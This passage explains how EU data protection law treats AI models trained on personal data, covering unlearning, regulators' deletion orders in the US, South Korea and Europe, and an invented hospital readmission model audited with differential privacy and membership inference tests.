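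A clinic that downloads an "unlearned" model and fine-tunes it on its own letters could therefore revive the sentence about the woman on the ferry. These experiments mostly used news articles, books and biographies, so they do not show how often a single sentence about one person would return. The results also matter less for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since outsiders cannot compress or retrain it. But compression and fine-tuning are routine for published weights, and the legal test covers means "reasonably likely to be used". A developer who relies on approximate unlearning alone would struggle to claim that the data are gone.

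### How a developer could check

A developer who had a model retrained without the data would not need unlearning, so unlearning has to be tested without that comparison. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, proposes stress tests. The tester compresses the model, or fine-tunes it on one part of the forgotten material and asks it about another part. The tester can also train a small program to look for the information in the model's internal values, in case the model still contains what it no longer outputs.

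Any test of whether erased data can be recovered from a model needs a control group, because compression and fine-tuning change the model's answers in general. Suppose the share of correct answers about people whose data were erased rises from 10 to 30 per cent after fine-tuning. If the share for comparable people who were never in the training data rises from 10 to 28 per cent, nearly all of the increase is a general effect of fine-tuning. If the share for the comparable people stays at 10 per cent, the model had kept the erased data.

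The hospital could also test its whole erasure procedure by adding records of invented patients to the training data and then erasing them, since it would know exactly what should disappear. The woman has to rely on the developer's records and on a regulator willing to read them.

### When the training was unlawful from the start

One person's erasure request may concern a single sentence, but if a company had no legal ground to train on any of 50,000 discharge letters, the whole model is in question. A supervisory authority can then fine the company, limit the processing for a time or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. It can do so without a complaint. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority can, according to the EDPB's opinion, order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The authority considers the risk to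 the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible, including whether retraining would remedy the infringement.

The opinion works through three scenarios for what happens to later use of the model.

**The same company keeps using a model that contains the data.** If the authority orders the company to delete the patients' data, the company cannot keep using them in its service. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether training and service are separate activities and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the service. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the service, it must count the unlawful training against itself, because patients would not expect this use and may face greater risks from it.

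**Another organisation deploys the model.** A clinic that buys the model is responsible for its own processing and must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check may be lighter where the risk to patients is lower. This partly addresses Kammeradvokaten's concern that a duty to verify everything would rule out large language models. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system declares that it complies with data protection law. Regulators may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

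**If the company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it**, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. The GDPR still covers new patients' details that a doctor enters, but processing them is not unlawful merely because the training was. Under Hamburg's original theses, every language model would have been in this position.

### Whether anonymisation launders the data

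A company could train a model on data it has no right to, remove anything that identifies people, and keep a valuable product. In *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, the World Privacy Forum argued about an American case that a company keeps the gains of its misconduct if it may go on using a model built on improperly obtained data. By the same reasoning, the EDPB's opinion leaves a company better off training first and removing the identifying information afterwards than asking permission.

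Under the opinion, authorities keep their powers over the unlawful training and over the anonymisation, which is itself processing, so the company can still face a fine or an erasure order. The company must also prove that the model is anonymous, and few language models would meet that standard. The GDPR exists to protect the people whose data are processed, and a model that reveals nothing about them does them no further harm.

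The reply protects the patients better than it deters the company. It depends on an authority finding out and acting. An order to destroy an anonymous model would also be hard to defend as proportionate, since the first factor the EDPB lists is the risk to data subjects. In practice, the penalty would have to be a fine large enough to take away the company's gain. The EDPB notes that Italian law forbids any use of unlawfully processed data. That ban might provide another remedy, but it is uncertain whether it covers a model that no longer contains the data.

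### Orders to delete models in the United States and South Korea

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models because of how they were built, without addressing what the weights contain. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. According to Mintz (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithm that originated even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

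In the next case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, had switched on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. Mintz gives the deadline as 90 days. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC required them to delete data collected illegally from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from the data and pay 1.5 million dollars.

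The Rite Aid order of December 2023 went further. The pharmacy chain's face-recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, and staff had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The complaint was mainly about the harm the system did, and less about how the company got the photographs. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes this extension of the remedy from unlawfully collected data to other kinds of illegality.

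Under this approach, anonymising a model would not spare it from deletion, because the order depends on the model's origin. That answers the laundering objection more directly than the EDPB does. But Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled without testing the terms at trial, and none of the four cases concerned a general-purpose language model, where the unlawful data might be a tiny part of the training data.

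The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given an unrelated company nearly three million users' photos. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but the announced terms do not include deletion. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open.

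The recipient, the face-recognition company Clarifai, deleted the photos and the models anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014 and did not say how long the models had been in use, so it may have benefited from them for years before deleting them.

South Korea has issued an order like the American ones. The payment service Kakao Pay sent its users' data abroad without their consent, and Alipay used the data to build a model that scored customers on whether they had enough money to pay. The data protection regulator, PIPC (2025), fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model, a step it saw as addressing the root cause of the violation. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to the sanctions against it, Edaily reported.

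### No European equivalent yet

No European data protection authority appears to have published an order to delete or retrain a model, although the EDPB recognised that power in an opinion in December 2024. European orders have dealt with services, datasets and information. In January 2025, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) barred the Chinese company DeepSeek, with immediate effect, from processing the data of people in Italy through its service. The order did not address the weights, which anyone could download. Garante Privacy (2026) also reports a provisional limit on Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people. According to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*, France and Greece ordered Clearview AI, which scraped faces from the web for its search tool, to delete data, but that account mentions no order about its models.

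The Italian decision against OpenAI, whose fine the Court of Rome reportedly annulled, did not require retraining either. The Italian authority ordered the company to run a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet about how ChatGPT collects data and how people can object or ask for correction and erasure, as Garante Privacy (2024) announced. During the case, OpenAI set up a form through which people can object to training on their data, as Chiara (2025) describes. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority has since published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

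Many people do ask for erasure. Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* counts 580 complaints about erasure in the Netherlands in 2024, the largest category of complaints there, and more than 7,000 in Spain since the GDPR took effect, though these concern every kind of organisation. Orders about datasets are also easier to enforce than orders about models. An inspector can look for a photograph in a database, but checking whether a model still retains information from it requires the stress tests described above, or proof of retraining. A small model trained on a single unlawful dataset would make the easiest first case, because retraining it is cheap and nobody has to work out how much the unlawful data contributed.

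## A worked example of one system protected at all three points

In this invented example, three public hospitals want to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, so that nurses can telephone those at highest risk. Together the hospitals have 72,000 suitable patients. About 2,000 object when they hear of the plan, and the hospitals set aside another 10,000, chosen at random, for testing. The hospitals train the model on the other 60,000, of whom 30,000 are from hospital A, 20,000 from B and 10,000 from C. Only the hospitals' staff will use the model.

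The EDPB tells authorities to examine four areas of a model's design when a developer claims that the model is anonymous. The choice of sources and the preparation of the data determine what goes into the training set. The training method largely determines what the model retains, and output measures limit what users can get out of it.

### Sources

The hospitals decide together why and how to use the records, so they are joint controllers and divide the duties between them in a contract. They hire a software company to coordinate the training. Under CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a summary of the French authority's recommendations, such a company is a processor if its customers also determine the techniques, but a controller if they give it only a goal and it designs the system. To keep the company a processor, the hospitals write the technical specification themselves.

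Public hospitals may be able to rely on their public task if a law gives them that mission, and they also need an exception for health data. The hospitals here define the model's purpose narrowly, as predicting readmission within 30 days for their own ward staff. Because they collected the records to treat people, they must check that this new purpose is compatible with the original one. The CNIL's factors for this check are the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for patients and the safeguards. The link is close, since the model supports follow-up care in the same hospitals.

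The hospitals use only their own inpatient records from the past four years. They leave out the psychiatric wards, which run a separate follow-up service, and decline a data broker's offer of pharmacy purchase records. An authority would want to see that each source suits the purpose and that the hospitals excluded inappropriate ones, so they keep a list of every source they considered and why they accepted or rejected it, along with the compatibility check and the notice to patients. The remaining risks are that an intruder could read the original files without using the model, and that patients who never saw the notice had no real chance to object.

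### Preparation and minimisation

Data minimisation requires the hospitals to use no more personal data than the model needs. The EDPB wants authorities to check whether a developer considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data and, if it used neither, why not. The hospitals first try summary tables, but training requires each patient's age, diagnosis and readmission in the same record. They therefore use one row per patient, with a code in place of the name.

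In a pilot, 22 of the 40 available columns predict readmission almost as well as all of them, so the hospitals drop the rest, along with all free text, which often mentions relatives. They replace ages with five-year bands and dates with the length of stay. They also merge any diagnosis with fewer than 50 patients into a broader group, because models tend to memorise rare records first, as the CNIL warns. The model can then no longer tell those illnesses apart, so its predictions for these patients are less accurate.

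Some people have been patients at two of the hospitals. If they appeared twice, a guarantee of ε = 2 per row would weaken to ε = 4 for them. The hospitals therefore use a shared secret key to turn each national patient number into a code, compare the codes and keep one row for each person. This comparison is processing of personal data, so they include it in the impact assessment and delete the lists of codes afterwards.

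As evidence, they keep the preparation scripts, the pilot results and their reasons for rejecting summary tables. The rows are still personal data, because a man in his nineties who stayed 61 days with an uncommon blood disease can be singled out even without his name.

### Training method

The relevant duties are security and data protection by design. The files stay in the hospitals, the software company sees only the combined updates, and noise added during training gives each patient a claimed differential privacy guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

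The CNIL advises against using deep learning by default. The hospitals compare a neural network of 300,000 weights with a simple formula of 120 weights, find them almost equally accurate, and choose the formula. With 500 training patients per weight, the formula has far less capacity to memorise patient data than the network, which would have had five weights per patient. The hospitals also penalise large weights during training, a common way to reduce overfitting.

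The way the hospitals add noise has a weakness. Each contributes a third of it, measured as variance. If A and B pooled their knowledge, they could subtract their own updates and noise from the total, leaving C's update with noise at only 58 per cent of the intended standard deviation. The claimed ε would not hold against them. Each hospital could add the full amount instead, but the total noise would then be 1.7 times as strong and the model less accurate. The hospitals accept the weakness and record it in their risk assessment.

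The developer keeps the training code, the settings, the calculation of ε over all the training steps, and a review by a programmer who did not write the code. The EDPB mentions code reviews and theoretical analyses as evidence that the developer built the model as planned.

### Output measures

A readmission score is personal data about the patient it describes, so the hospitals must keep it accurate, explain it to her and let her contest it. Staff log in and see "low", "medium" or "high" instead of an exact probability. The system logs every query and blocks bulk requests. A nurse decides whom to telephone, and a high score can lead only to a call. If a hospital later used the scores to ration rehabilitation places, the rules on automated decisions might apply and the hospital would have to repeat its assessment.

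The evidence here consists of the logs, the error rates for each age group and illness, and a record of the scores that patients disputed. Some patients will still get the wrong score. These measures also do not protect the weights, which an administrator at any of the hospitals could copy onto a memory stick.

### An audit of the claimed ε

The claim of ε = 2 depends on the code doing what the design describes. If a programmer had limited the influence of each batch of patients instead of each patient, the calculation would still give 2, but the real protection could be much weaker. The hospitals therefore attack their own model to test its protection.

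They run a membership inference attack on 10,000 training records and on the 10,000 records they set aside. The attack uses the model's exact probabilities and a set of comparison models, which are cheap to train at this size. It flags 30 of the training records and 10 of the others, so the true-positive rate (TPR) is 0.3 per cent and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.1 per cent. Differential privacy requires that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranged, this gives

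ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR).

With δ at one in a million, the result is ln 3, or about 1.1. This is an estimate of the minimum value of ε, and the hospitals claim a maximum of 2, so the figures are consistent. That doesn't prove the claim, because a better attack might produce a higher estimate. An audit is more useful for exposing a false claim. If the attack had flagged 840 training records and 10 others, the estimate would have been ln 84, or about 4.4, and the hospitals would have had to look for a mistake in the code.

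Ten false positives are too few for a firm estimate. With the same 30 correct flags, 4 false positives by chance would have given an estimate of ln 7.5, just over 2, seemingly refuting the claim, while 17 would have given an estimate below 0.6. Allowing for chance in both counts, the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.4 to 1.9, so the hospitals can defend a lower bound nearer 0.4 than 1.1. Ten times as many records on each side, flagged at the same rates, would narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.3, but the hospitals do not have 100,000 patients to set aside. Since ε describes the training procedure, they could instead train several models on different random divisions of the patients and pool the counts, although the same people would then recur in the tests.

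The hospitals also have to choose the attack's cut-off before they count. If they tried 50 cut-offs and reported the one with the highest ratio, luck would inflate the result.

The audit gives even less information about an unusual patient. Suppose 20 of the 60,000 patients share a pattern of illness that makes them easy to detect. On average, only three or four of them will be among the 10,000 training records in the test. Even if the attack flagged every one, they would account for about three of the 30 flags, and nobody would notice. Each of the 20 patients also has a five in six chance of not being tested.

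The hospitals can test the protection for such a patient directly by training 100 models with her record and 100 without it, then counting how often the attack flags her as present in the training data. With 100 models, the smallest measurable false-positive rate above zero is 1 per cent, or one false flag, and at that rate ε = 2 allows about seven correct flags. The difference between one false flag and seven correct ones is too small to rely on, though 60 correct flags would reveal a serious fault. For the unusual patient, the evidence therefore comes mainly from the mathematics and the code review, and the audit is a check for gross errors.

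### Tools for the tests

ML Privacy Meter, Murakonda and Shokri's Python library that gives each training record a risk score, runs membership inference attacks at two levels of access. The first uses only the model's predictions and the second also uses its weights, so the hospitals could measure how much more a thief with the weights would learn than a nurse who sees only the predictions. The library also plots the attacks' true positives against their false positives and compares the risk between groups of records.

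Murakonda and Shokri suggest also using the tool to choose ε. Because ε is a worst-case limit and the practical risk may be much lower, a developer could measure the risk at several values and use a looser setting to gain accuracy. That is reasonable if all the settings being compared are strict enough. A low measured risk would be a poor reason for the hospitals to move ε from 2 to 8, because they would be giving up a limit that covers every patient and every attack because of a good result against one kind of attack.

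The CNIL has helped to build a testing tool. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced the project, whose name stands for Privacy Auditing of AI Models, in June 2025. The partners complained that the research was scattered, that experimental code needed a lot of work before companies could use it, and that privacy tests had no common framework. PEReN, the French government's unit for digital regulation, was mainly responsible for writing the software. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributed its knowledge of attacks, a research project led by the institute Inria gave scientific direction, and the CNIL steered the work and supplied the legal framework.

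The partners published the first version on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). About 30 companies had already tried it, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library covers five steps: connecting to the model, setting up the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and writing a report. It can test for membership inference, reconstruction of training data and inference of a person's attributes, with or without access to the model's weights. It has connectors for chatbots behind an OpenAI-style interface, language models stored in the common GGUF format, and classifiers built with PyTorch. The hospitals' formula is a classifier, so they could probably connect it with little work if they wrote it in PyTorch.

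The partners warn that a clean result can't rule out leakage. They also plan a scientific challenge, and a workshop in early 2027.

Running an attack test on patients' records is itself processing of personal data. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for volunteers to try PANAME, treated the trial as scientific research and presumed it compatible with the purpose of the original training. Participants had to identify a legal ground, work in a secure environment with restricted access, keep a record of their work and base no decision about an individual on the results. That reasoning relied partly on the partners using a common method and sharing what they learned. A hospital running a routine check for its own use has a weaker claim to be doing research, so it should include the tests in its impact assessment from the start.

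### The file an authority would ask for

The EDPB's opinion lists the documents that an authority should ideally find. The table sets them beside what the hospitals keep.

| What the EDPB lists | What the hospitals keep |
|---|---|
| The impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one | A joint assessment that also covers the comparison of patient numbers and the audit |
| Advice from the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on compliance | The written advice of all three officers, with the hospitals' replies |
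| Measures taken at the design stage, the attackers considered, and the measures for each data source | Attackers ranging from a curious nurse to two hospitals acting together; the reasons for each source and column |
| Measures throughout the model's life | Code reviews, a history of versions, a yearly repeat of the audit, a plan for withdrawing the model |
| Evidence of resistance to attack: the ratio of data to weights, the likelihood of re-identification, who tested what and when, and the results | 500 patients per weight; ε and δ for each patient; the counts of 30 and 10 with the range from 0.4 to 1.9 |
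| Information for organisations that use the model and for the people concerned | A manual that states the remaining risks; the notice to patients |

The entry on resistance is the easiest to fill in misleadingly. "Estimated ε of 1.1, below the claimed 2" is true, but an authority could not tell from it that the estimate depends on ten records. The list of attackers needs the same care, because the hospitals chose their tests according to who could reach the model. The CNIL asks for scenarios from the weakest attacker to the strongest. It also recommends giving users a way to report incidents, which may let a nurse who notices something odd expose a leak before the yearly audit does.

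With this file, the hospitals have a reasonable case that the model is anonymous as long as only their staff can use it. They gain little from arguing this, because they already have a legal ground and secure servers for the patients' files, and protecting the weights too adds almost nothing to the cost. It is therefore sensible for them to protect the weights as personal data anyway.

### If the hospitals publish the weights

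A year later, a university asks the hospitals to put the weights online so that others can use the model. Publishing the weights would not change the sources, the preparation or the calculation of ε, and the limit of ε = 2 would still hold against anyone who downloaded them. But much of the rest of the file would no longer support its conclusions.

None of the output measures work against someone who downloads the model. That person gets exact probabilities instead of three levels and can run unlimited queries with no login or log, and no nurse checks the score before it is used.

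Making the model public weakens the claim that it is anonymous, because the hospitals can no longer argue that an insurer has no access to it. A public model may need stricter testing than an internal one. An insurer may know that a customer lives near hospital A and was ill that year, and so put the chance that he is in the training data at 50 per cent. At ε = 2, access to the weights could raise that estimate to 88 per cent. Being in the data reveals a hospital stay, which the customer may not have disclosed.

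If the model is not anonymous, publishing it discloses health data, and the hospitals' legal ground for predicting readmissions does not cover that disclosure. The claim that the model is anonymous hardly mattered while the weights stayed on the hospitals' servers, but whether publication is lawful depends on it.

The audit tested only whether an attacker could use the model's probabilities to tell if a patient's record was in the data. Someone who downloads the model can also study each weight. Apart from the noise, the weight for a diagnosis group of 50 patients mostly reflects what happened to those 50. The hospitals would have to repeat the attack with the weights, and also test whether someone can infer a patient's diagnosis or readmission.

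The plan to withdraw the model also fails once its weights are published. Inside the hospitals, a model that does badly in an audit is replaced and the old version deleted, but published weights stay wherever people have saved them. The CNIL noted in August 2026 that people can modify such models, train them on new data or combine them with others before releasing them again.

The hospitals' stated purpose covered only their own wards, so the compatibility check, the notice and the 2,000 objections did not address publishing the formula. According to the EDPB, the context of deployment can include whether a developer intends to use a model internally or distribute it. Patients who accepted a telephone call from a nurse may not accept publication of the formula. The impact assessment also has to cover people who were never in the data, since an insurer could use the formula to score applicants.

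The hospitals could ask patients again and retrain with ε = 0.5, so that a 50 per cent suspicion that someone's records were used in training could rise to at most 62 per cent. The model would be less accurate, probably most of all for patients with uncommon illnesses. Alternatively, the hospitals could keep the weights to themselves and let other hospitals send queries. That would preserve the logs, the limits and the possibility of withdrawal, but the other hospitals would have to send their own patients' details to a server they do not control.
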